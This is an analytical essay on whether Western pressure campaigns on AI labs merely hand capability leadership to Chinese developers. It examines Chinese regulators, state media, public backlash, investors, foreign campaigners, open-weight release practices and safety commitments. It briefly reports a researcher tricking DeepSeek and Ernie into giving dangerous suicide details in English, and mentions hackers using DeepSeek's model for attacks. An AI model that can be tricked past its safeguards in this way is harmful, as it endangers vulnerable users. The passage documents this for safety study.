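# Chinese AI Developers, Western Pressure Campaigns and the Objection to One-Sided Restraint

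## Chinese developers, Western campaigns and the objection to one-sided restraint

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised effort, by outsiders or a company's own staff, to change the company's conduct by threatening its reputation, sales, hiring or funding. Campaigners worried about advanced AI target the Western companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They ask for outside testing, slower releases or published limits on what a company will build. A concession is a safety measure a developer adopts because someone pressed for it.

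Critics of these campaigns argue that Chinese companies build models nearly as capable and face no such pressure, so concessions by Western laboratories alone move leadership in AI capability to less constrained rivals. This is the unilateral restraint objection. Whether it holds depends on facts about particular companies, such as who funds them, who buys from them and how they release their models. Some of those facts changed during 2026, so any claim about Chinese developers needs a date.

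### How a pressure campaign works

Suppose campaigners want OpenAI to let outside testers examine every new model for a month before release. They cannot order this, but they can harm the company if it refuses. Bad press may worry business customers, who have other suppliers, and a boycott reduces subscriptions. Researchers the company badly wants may resign or turn down its offers, and investors may start asking about the dispute. OpenAI's managers then compare a month's delay with the harm of letting the dispute continue, and they concede if the dispute looks worse. A company can ignore such a campaign unless it depends on people who hear the complaint, care about it and can take their money or labour elsewhere.

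A concession is often a written promise, such as a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on severe risks, the thresholds that trigger action and the action it will then take. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model out of general release once it can break into well-defended computer networks without expert help. Campaigners can then hold the developer to what it wrote.

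All of this is reputational pressure, which works through what people think of a company. Market-access pressure is the threat that a government will bar or restrict a product in its territory, or fine the company that sells it. A developer may ignore reputational pressure but be very sensitive to market-access pressure.

In the West, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories asked the US government, rather than their employers, to back an international framework that could slow AI development, arguing that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one laboratory from slowing down alone. The staff most willing to press for restraint had thus, in effect, accepted much of the objection to one-sided restraint. OpenAI's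 chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so it is hard to see the petition as pressure on OpenAI.

### Open weights, distillation and lag

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that the public can download. Anyone may download, use and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's app or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

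The difference matters for safety because the developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the product. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls and cannot recall the copies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model for any purpose, including cyber attacks. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

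Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning the model displays, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that many observers credit the method with much of the recent Chinese progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If the observers are right, a Western slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, since they would have less to copy.

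The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. Lag is the time a rival takes to match a capability after it first appears at the frontier. Estimates for Chinese models in late 2026 range from about three to nine months. Lag varies by capability, so a developer can be close behind in writing code and much further behind in exploiting security flaws.

### Six Chinese developers

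DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model built for step-by-step reasoning. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* cites people familiar with the deal as saying that the company had raised about 100 billion yuan (US$15 billion) in a single round by October 2026. The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the biggest investors. DeepSeek was not yet publicly listed but was preparing to be. It sells at low prices to customers in China, the United States and elsewhere. Shares in two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, fell when it released V4.1 Flash in September.

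Moonshot AI, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models, is also still private. Investors valued it at about US$50 billion in its latest round, and it has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, both of which sell competing models. Moonshot makes money from chatbot subscriptions and from supplying its technology to businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In July 2026 it released Kimi K3 with open weights and claimed that only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI outperformed it.

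Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models, was the first developer of large language models to list in Hong Kong. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan, five times that of a year earlier, and its net loss was about 2 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue from installing models on clients' own machines, but it has moved to cloud sales. Its API business and platform brought in 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 15.2% a year before, according to 李 (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The company raised a further HK$31.4 billion or so by placing new shares in July.

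MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It raised HK$4.82 billion there and another HK$16.04 billion in July from a share sale and a bond issue, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. The company sells consumer products, such as the Hailuo video generator, and sells businesses and developers access to its models. In its half-year statement, MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of US$116.6 million and described its video model H3 as an open-weight release. Customers outside mainland China supplied 60.8% of revenue, according to 卜 (2026) in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. A foreign ban would therefore threaten a large part of MiniMax's business.

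Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is a listed e-commerce group that also rents out computing power. Its AI cloud and computing division brought in 60.97 billion yuan of the group's 271.52 billion yuan in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) reports that car makers, financial firms and biotechnology companies were among the customers that bought more, while the division that houses Alibaba's AI laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on the company's adjusted measure. Alibaba makes a profit on renting out computing power but loses money on its public assistant. The group pays for its AI investment with money from its own business and from shareholders, who bought US$10 billion of shares in a placement in August.

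Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, runs the messaging service WeChat and a large games business. According to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*, games and other value-added services brought in 98.3 billion of its 207.3 billion yuan of revenue in the September quarter, and demand for AI lifted its cloud unit. Tencent released its Hy4 model in November 2026 and runs it on its cloud and in its own products, including the workplace assistant WorkBuddy, which has more than 10 million daily users. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) classes Hy4 as an open-source model.

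Some of these six developers have invested in others. Tencent has money in DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Alibaba has money in Moonshot. They also differ in how exposed they are to opinion abroad. A scandal in Europe could cost MiniMax a good share of its sales, while Tencent would still have its games and a messaging service that much of China uses every day.

Until recently, Chinese developers followed fairly uniform release practices. Meinhardt and colleagues found in December 2025 that more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models openly and that licences were becoming less restrictive. In 2024 Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research use, but in 2025 it released Qwen3 under terms that allow anyone to modify and redistribute it. Releasing models openly earned researchers credibility abroad and attracted outside developers who built on the companies' models.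 It also put pressure on rivals. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

By November 2026, Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen without the weights, Ding and Anderson report, and Tencent and Moonshot had cut offensive cyber functions from Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. Zhipu still published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The Straits Times reported in October that DeepSeek was spending more on developing open-source models. When a developer removes a dangerous skill from a model that anyone can download, outsiders may be able to train the skill back in. Withholding the weights keeps control with the developer, but a company that sells cloud access also has a commercial reason to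 withhold them.

Beijing has not settled the matter either. Webster notes that in a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and then, in his next point, for security and controllability.

### The objection in four premises

The objection to one-sided restraint comes mainly from American laboratories and policymakers. Axios reported their fear that if America slowed down alone, China would take the lead, since its openly released models were already catching up. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone loses, so nobody slows. Washington could in principle solve this among American companies with a rule that binds them all, but it has no such power over DeepSeek, which is why the Chinese case is so important to the argument.

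Stated in full, the objection needs four premises:

1. Western laboratories give something up. A company that announces what it had already decided to do has conceded nothing.
2. Chinese developers do not give up anything comparable. Here the relevant evidence is their conduct, whatever their motives.
3. The concession costs the Western laboratory capability or time. A month of outside testing before each release may well do so, while publishing a safety framework may cost little beyond staff hours.
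4. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a Western one, whether because Chinese developers take fewer precautions, because open weights spread dangerous skills, or because of what the Chinese state would do with the advantage.

The objection fails against a given demand if any of these premises is false for that demand, and each can be tested separately. For example, Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights is evidence against the second premise but does not affect the fourth. The fourth premise also includes different reasons for concern. Someone who fears open weights has less to fear from a closed Chinese model, but someone who fears the Chinese state may fear that model as much as an open one.

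Critics tend to skip a step between the third premise and the fourth. A concession that shortens an American lead from six months to five still leaves the United States ahead. To establish that a concession is dangerous, a critic has to show either that it is large enough to put China ahead or that a narrower lead is itself harmful, perhaps because it leaves less time to prepare defences.

Leakage is the share of a concession's intended slowdown that rivals' continued progress offsets. Suppose a laboratory holds back a capability for four months, and a Chinese developer, working independently, releases the same capability one month into the delay. The capability has been delayed by one month instead of four, so leakage is three quarters. Leakage therefore depends heavily on how far the follower lags behind and on whether it really works independently.

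People on both sides also confuse the question of whether Western campaigners can influence Chinese developers with the question of whether anyone can. Even if open letters from London never affect DeepSeek, others can still put pressure on it. Chinese regulators had reportedly opened a data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot by October 2026, and foreign governments, investors and large customers have their own ways to apply pressure. Campaigners deciding where to spend effort need to know whether Western campaigns reach China. The second premise depends only on whether anyone can influence Chinese developers, because a developer that restrains itself on Beijing's orders is still restrained.

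The first test is who can put pressure on a Chinese developer. The next tests compare the developers' safety promises with what they published, then examine what foreign bans and laws changed and why the restrictions of late 2026 came about. The last tests cover how far Chinese developers lag behind Western ones and how much that lag depends on Western models. Knowing both makes it possible to calculate whether a concession raises or lowers total risk, and to choose demands that can withstand Chinese competition.

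## Identifying who can put pressure on a Chinese developer

A Chinese AI developer needs users, money, skilled staff and permission to operate, and anyone who can withhold one of these has some power over it. Western laboratories need the same things, but the Chinese state can withdraw permission at short notice and influence most of the rest. To find out who had power in a past dispute, it helps to check whether the company changed its conduct and, if so, whether it did so before or after officials stepped in.

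### Chinese regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, matters most to an AI developer. Since August 2023, a company has had to assess and file a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. The rule applies at least to services that could influence public opinion, which covers almost any chatbot. The filing works as a licence. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, no model can legally launch in China until it has met the CAC's standards.

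Before filing, a company tests its model against 31 listed risks. The first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, though Western testers would recognize some of the others. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language the service supports, and update it at least once a month. It must also filter its training data.

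These rules affect what models will answer. When the China Media Project asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also repeated official talking points. The DeepSeek answer came through an outside hosting company, so the restriction was part of the model itself and not just a filter on DeepSeek's own app.

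The CAC's power has limits. The filing duty applies to services for the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing it. Beijing also sees AI as a source of national strength, so it has reason not to demand anything that would badly slow the leading companies. Those companies also help write the rules. Of the 17 that signed an industry safety pledge in December 2024, ten contributed to the CAC's standards. Other ministries have their own tools, including the export controls Beijing drafted in October 2026.

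### How companies reacted to the rules on humanlike AI

The rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are a good test of the CAC's power because the largest companies reacted before the deadline. When the CAC published a draft for comment, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companion apps or nearly all chatbots.

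The CAC and four other government departments issued the final version on 10 April. It covers services that imitate a person's personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. It exempts customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* sets out the main duties:

- Providers must not design a service to make users emotionally dependent on it.
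- They must remind users to take a break after two hours and warn those who seem too dependent.
- They must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need parental consent before offering other humanlike services to children under 14.
- They must submit a safety assessment to provincial regulators when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
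- App stores must check for that assessment before listing the app.

The rules did not ban companion characters for adults. Even so, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, announced in early July that they would disable the characters users had created in their Qwen and Doubao apps (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post). Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen had about 166 million.

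Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, explains that regulators had not yet published detailed standards, so developers did not know what would count as compliance. They removed the whole feature rather than guess. Many users were upset, including some who had modelled characters on dead relatives or partners and had about ten days to say goodbye. Others suggested checking users' identities or charging for access instead. ByteDance and Alibaba let people save their conversations but still removed the feature, because the vague rule worried them more than the angry users did.

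But the pressure was uneven. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. Smaller companion apps kept running. Some of the activity probably moved to less prominent services, and a small developer may have less to fear from the CAC than ByteDance does.

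Companies also take some precautions that the CAC's sample tests do not cover. The sample questions accompanying the CAC's standard included none on suicide, but when a researcher at the China Media Project put eleven increasingly worrying questions about it to DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 in 2025, all three urged him to seek help. DeepSeek and Ernie gave dangerous details when he tricked them in English, but the same trick failed in Chinese. This was one person's small test, but the difference between languages is what we would expect if companies pay most attention to their home regulator.

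### State media

Companies and their investors take a hostile article in state media as a warning that a regulator may act next. In August 2021 the Economic Information Daily, a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua, called online games "spiritual opium". Tencent's shares fell by about a tenth during the day, and within hours the company announced tighter limits on children's playing time. At the end of the month regulators imposed a stricter limit on the whole industry.

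Tencent therefore gave way to an article before it had received an order, because people read the article as a sign of what the government might do. An outside campaigner can send evidence to a Chinese journalist, but the Party decides which campaigns its newspapers join and can also end them.

### The Chinese public

Chinese users can abandon a product, complain to officials and shame a company on social media. Two scandals show when this works.

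The first concerns Baidu, China's largest search engine. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with cancer, searched it for treatment, and the top result was a hospital run by the armed police in Beijing. His family paid 200,000 yuan for an immunotherapy that doctors described as experimental, and it did not save him, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu ordered to change how it operates by China’s internet watchdog*. Before he died in April 2016, Wei publicly criticised both the hospital and Baidu, which let advertisers pay for prominent places in its results.

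His story spread after he died. On 2 May the CAC sent investigators to Baidu, which expressed regret the same day and said it had begun its own inquiry (Fortune, 2016). Baidu's shares fell by almost 14% within days. A week later the CAC concluded that paid ranking had influenced Wei's choice of hospital. It ordered Baidu to review its medical adverts and limit them to 30% of a results page (Fortune, *China Curbing Healthcare Ads on Baidu After Student's Death*, 2016). Baidu accepted the decision, and its chief executive, Robin Li, then told staff in an email that the company could go out of business if it did not quickly win back users' trust (Fortune, 2016).

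Public anger influenced Baidu mostly through the regulator. The company had kept selling similar adverts despite earlier criticism. Analysts estimated that medical advertisers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Baidu also controlled about 80% of Chinese search, so angry users had few good alternatives. Li may well have feared losing users, but he sent his email after the regulator had acted. Propaganda officials also limited the anger by banning further reporting on the scandal, according to an article republished by the Independent Chinese PEN Center, a writers' organisation.

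Zao was a much smaller target. The dating company Momo launched this app at the end of August 2019. It used a single photograph to put the user's face on a film star's body, and it went to the top of the free download charts within days. The user agreement gave the developer a free and permanent right to every uploaded photograph, and allowed it to pass that right to others. Events then moved quickly:

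1. Users objected within hours, and Chinese legal experts said the clause was unlawful. By Saturday 31 August the developer had removed it, according to MIT Technology Review.
2. On Sunday Zao said that it understood users' concerns and would fix the problems, as Zhang (2019), in *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules*, reported.
3. On Monday Tencent's WeChat blocked links from Zao, citing security risks, after many users had reported the app, according to TechNode (2019).
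4. On Tuesday the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned Momo's executives and told them to revise the user agreement and their handling of data, TechNode (2019) reported. Zao apologised the same day and said it would not store users' facial information, according to Zhao (2019), in *Face-Swap App Zao Apologizes for User ‘Confusion’ and Promises Data Protection*.

Here the public did move the company directly, since the company dropped the clause about three days before the ministry summoned anyone, though it may also have done so partly to avoid trouble with officials. The promise about facial data is harder to credit to users because it came on the same day as the summons.

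The two cases differ largely because Zao had less to lose by giving way. It could delete a paragraph and carry on, while Baidu stood to lose a large part of its revenue. Zao's users could also delete the app without missing much. Its rating in Apple's store fell to 1.9 stars out of 5 at one point, according to Caixin Global (2019).

Chatbot users are more like Zao's users, because someone who dislikes DeepSeek can switch to Doubao in a minute. But people complain about what they can see, such as an intrusive privacy clause or a deleted AI companion. They can't easily tell that a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Public anger is therefore a poor way to get dangerous capabilities tested unless there has already been an accident.

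### Investors and exchanges

Investors can refuse to fund a developer or sell its shares, and a stock exchange can delay its listing or require it to disclose risks. Such pressure could matter a lot to companies raising money as fast as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Since March 2023, a Chinese company that wants to list in Hong Kong has also had to file with China's securities regulator, so Beijing has a say in listings outside the mainland.

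None of the cases above shows shareholders demanding a safer product. Shares in Baidu, Momo and Tencent fell when officials or state media turned against the companies or seemed likely to. Investors were mainly reacting to the risk of punishment, which makes their pressure hard to separate from the state's. Some investors also have a conflict of interest. If Alibaba and Tencent insisted on strict testing at Moonshot, people would ask why they did not do the same with their own models.

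### Staff and scientists

Skilled employees can resign or protest, but a large protest in 2019 won little from Chinese technology companies. Programmers set up a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, an American site for sharing code, to oppose working from 9am to 9pm six days a week. More than 200,000 accounts endorsed it within weeks. Several Chinese companies, including Tencent, blocked the page in their web browsers, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly defended long hours. In 2021 China's highest court said that such schedules were illegal.

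AI researchers are scarcer than ordinary programmers, so they probably have more bargaining power. But a researcher who moves between Chinese laboratories does not reduce the total risk. Senior scientists can also exert influence from within the official system. According to the China Media Project, two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety contributed to the CAC's standards. This work is slow but gives them influence over rules that every public chatbot must follow.

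### Foreign customers

Customers abroad can stop buying, which would hurt MiniMax far more than Tencent. A boycott has little direct effect on a company that publishes open weights, because people who run the model themselves pay the developer nothing. Foreign governments can also ban a product.

Greenpeace's Detox campaign shows how foreign buyers can change what happens in China. In July 2011 Greenpeace published evidence that two Chinese textile factories were discharging hazardous chemicals. Few shoppers in Europe had heard of these factories, so Greenpeace put its demands to well-known brands with commercial links to them. Within about two months Puma, Nike and Adidas had promised to remove hazardous chemicals from their supply chains, and H&M soon followed. Factories that wanted these brands' orders then had a commercial reason to clean up.

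The campaign worked less well on Li-Ning, a Chinese sportswear brand. The company joined a shared plan with Western brands in November 2011, but Greenpeace later ranked it among the companies that had failed to keep their commitments. Li-Ning sold mostly in China, so Greenpeace's supporters abroad could not take much business away from it.

In AI, the equivalent of Nike would be a Western cloud company that hosts Chinese models, or a software company that builds products on them. Either could refuse any model that had not passed an outside test. This might influence a developer that sells access to a closed model abroad, but if the weights are open, another host can offer the same model the next day.

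### Foreign campaigners

Campaigners outside China can publish evidence and criticise a company abroad, but Chinese law limits what they can do inside the country. Under a law in force since January 2017, a foreign non-governmental organisation (NGO) has to register an office with the police and find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it. For a short project it can instead work through a Chinese partner that files the project with the authorities. Without one of these arrangements, it may not run activities in mainland China or pay anyone there to run them. The police can inspect a registered organisation's offices and question its staff.

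The law is therefore more permissive of research and quiet discussion than of public confrontation. A London group cannot legally hire Chinese activists to campaign against DeepSeek without official cooperation, but it can still publish its findings in London and, with the required paperwork, hold a technical workshop with a Chinese university.

Even if the criticism reaches people in China, it may make them more supportive of its target. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2018) tested this with an online survey of 1,200 Chinese people in February 2016. He randomly divided them into three groups. One read nothing, and the other two read a short report of a spokeswoman criticising the state of women's rights in China. One version said she was American, and the other said she spoke for the African Union.

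People who had read the American criticism were about 6.6 percentage points less likely than the first group to express dissatisfaction with women's rights, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no measurable effect. The main result had a p-value of 0.02, which means that if the criticism had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

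When Gruffydd-Jones then told the people who had read criticism that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people, the backlash disappeared. The original effect had also been stronger among those with more national pride. Both results suggest that people were defending their country and that the facts about women's rights had little effect on their reaction.

State media decides how many people hear such criticism. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011, and found that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported 228. It favoured American criticism and almost never reported complaints that revealed specific abuses. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, it carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. Editors seem to have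 chosen the criticism that would do the government least harm.

A later experiment complicates this. In June 2021, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read (*Who Reads Criticism Matters*, 2026). One reported American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, another was a neutral story about vaccinating foreign students, and the third was about monster films. He then randomly gave each person either the criticism or the film article.

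The 397 people who had wanted to read the criticism hardly reacted to it. Among the others, who tended to be more nationalist, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points. They also became 5.2 points more likely to call China democratic. The criticism barely changed their view of how China had handled COVID-19, but even as it increased their support for the government, it made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the matter.

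These effects are modest, and both samples were more urban and educated than China as a whole. The surveys also measured attitudes to the government a few minutes after people had read a short text, not decisions about whether to stop using DeepSeek. Still, readers could easily see American criticism of a famous Chinese AI company as an attack on China by a rival, which is what caused trouble in both experiments.

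### Two scandals with opposite reactions

In 2020 the Swedish clothing company H&M published a statement about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang and said it would not source cotton there. Few people in China noticed at the time. In March 2021, two days after Western governments imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang, the Communist Youth League attacked the statement on social media. Chinese shopping sites quickly removed H&M's products, and map apps stopped showing its shops. H&M's sales in China fell by about a quarter in the three months to May.

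H&M gave Western critics what they wanted and lost Chinese customers because of it. Anta, a Chinese sportswear company, did the opposite, announcing that it would leave an international cotton standards body and keep buying cotton from Xinjiang. A Chinese AI developer could face a similar choice. If it publicly accepts an American group's demand during a dispute over technology, commentators at home may accuse it of giving in to foreigners, even if the demand is sensible.

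The Chinese reaction to He Jiankui was very different. In November 2018 He, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, including more than 100 Chinese scientists who published an open letter within about a day. Chinese health authorities ordered an investigation, his university dismissed him in January 2019, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison that December.

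Hardly anyone defended He as a victim of foreign hostility. He had broken Chinese ethical guidelines, and respected Chinese colleagues were among the first to say so. Foreign outrage probably made the case more embarrassing for Beijing, but we can't tell how much pressure it added, because Chinese scientists and officials had their own reasons to act. The case does show that foreign and Chinese critics can attack the same conduct without causing a backlash.

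### Copying a Western campaign

The most common mistake is to assume that a tactic that worked on a Western brand will work unchanged on a Chinese one. Suppose campaigners persuade an American laboratory to accept outside testing by publishing an open letter, briefing journalists and encouraging customers to cancel. They then write a similar letter about "reckless Chinese AI" that names DeepSeek, and get several American senators to sign it.

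The first letter worried the American laboratory because its customers and staff read it. Most of DeepSeek's Chinese users will hear of the second letter only if state media reports it, probably as an American attempt to hold back a successful Chinese company. Politicians reinforce that impression. Public Seminar gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing.

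The campaign has failed in this way when people start defending the company because it is Chinese. Commentators praise it for standing up to America, and users download its app to show support. Worst of all, Chinese researchers who had raised the same safety concern may go quiet to avoid accusations of helping foreigners. It is less worrying if the company merely ignores the letter, since Western companies ignore many such letters too.

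People have less reason to defend the nation when a complaint is about a specific flaw in one model that Chinese researchers can check for themselves. The experiments and the He Jiankui case both suggest this, although neither involved an AI company.

The table ranks the sources of pressure by how much they changed Chinese companies' conduct in these cases. Because the ranking reflects only past effects, it may understate foreign customers' power over a company such as MiniMax.

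| Rank | Source of pressure | What it can withhold | Best evidence of effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese regulators | Permission to operate | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed companion features by the July 2026 deadline | Less hold over small apps and models used only inside a company |
| 2 | State media | Official approval | Tencent tightened limits on children's gaming hours after a hostile article in 2021 | The Party chooses the targets |
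| 3 | Chinese public | Use of the product | Zao dropped its photo clause before the ministry acted | Works best when giving way is cheap; censors can stop the discussion |
| 4 | Foreign customers | Sales abroad | Western brands took Greenpeace's demands to their Chinese suppliers | Weak against companies that sell mostly in China or give models away |
| 5 | Staff and scientists | Skilled work and professional approval | Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui within about a day, and officials punished him | Technology companies resisted the 2019 protest over working hours |
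| 6 | Investors and exchanges | Money and listings | Share prices fell during the Baidu, Zao and Tencent disputes | Investors mostly reacted to the state |
| 7 | Foreign campaigners acting alone | Good reputation abroad | Li-Ning signed up to a chemicals plan but did not deliver | The 2017 NGO law and nationalist backlash |

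## Checking Chinese developers' safety promises against what they published

Most of the leading Chinese developers have signed safety promises, some in nearly the same words as their Western rivals. If they kept those promises, that would cast serious doubt on the objection's second premise, that Chinese developers give up nothing comparable, but signing without following through would be little evidence against it.

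Two sets of promises matter most. Companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

### The Chinese signatories at Seoul

Accounts differ on how many Chinese companies made the Seoul commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, names only Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) names Zhipu, MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.ai.

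The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added companies to the list on 7 February 2025, which explains the difference. When the summit opened on 21 May 2024, the government had announced 16 signatories, including Zhipu. MLex (2025) identified the later additions as MiniMax, 01.ai and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. These brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. Singer was right when he published his article, ten days before the additions.

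When each company signed also affects how harshly to judge it. Signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Zhipu had almost nine months to write one. MiniMax and 01.ai joined only days before the summit, so nobody could reasonably have expected much from them by then.

### How the two texts differ

The table compares the main promises.

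| Subject | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess safety before public release and keep testing throughout the model's life |
| Thresholds | Define the level of severe risk that would be intolerable | No equivalent set of red lines |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Fix vulnerabilities and other risks promptly |
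| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Be open about what models can and cannot do |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take suitable safety measures |

The promises on testing are similar, and both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. The main difference is that a Seoul signatory has to say in advance which results would be intolerable, and promises to stop if it cannot reduce the risk. Anthropic's framework, for example, sets thresholds for helping to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that signed only the Chinese text can get alarming results and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its word.

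A weakness of the Seoul text is that each company sets its own thresholds. A developer could set them so high that no model would reach them for years.

Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence. He also points out that the Chinese text is more demanding than the Seoul text on data security and critical infrastructure. The Chinese text may also become law, since recommendations that the Alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

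In July 2025, five more companies signed a slightly updated version of the Alliance's commitments. It asks signatories to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk framework that does contain red lines, including one against making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents. They wrote it as an example for companies to adopt, so Chinese developers that wanted to meet the Seoul standard have had a Chinese framework to copy since then.

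### Who published a framework

Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by late 2025. They add that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. The eight seem to include the three Chinese companies, since only twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. If so, twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China kept the promise, some of them late, and five did not.

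The gap could be luck, since only three of the companies are Chinese. If eight of the 20 had failed at random, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about one time in 20. This suggests a real difference but doesn't prove one, particularly as two of the three joined late.

It is unclear whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.ai had published a framework by December 2026. That year, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks while it made the model harder to use for attacks, and it limited the most sensitive offensive functions to verified users. According to Inc. Russia, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as a reason for delaying a release. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counted the staged release among the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. However, the delay applied to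 only one model, whereas a published framework would state the thresholds for delaying later ones.

The clearest Chinese framework came from DeepSeek, which never joined the Seoul list. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026.

Meanwhile, Western laboratories that had published frameworks were weakening them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing a collective action problem much like the prisoner's dilemma behind the objection to one-sided restraint. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that studies AI risk, said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned their red lines for halting development. The institute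 feared this would push other companies to lower their standards too.

Written promises do not always predict what a company does. Liu reports that by early December Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work, even though it had dropped its promise to pause.

### How many models came with published tests

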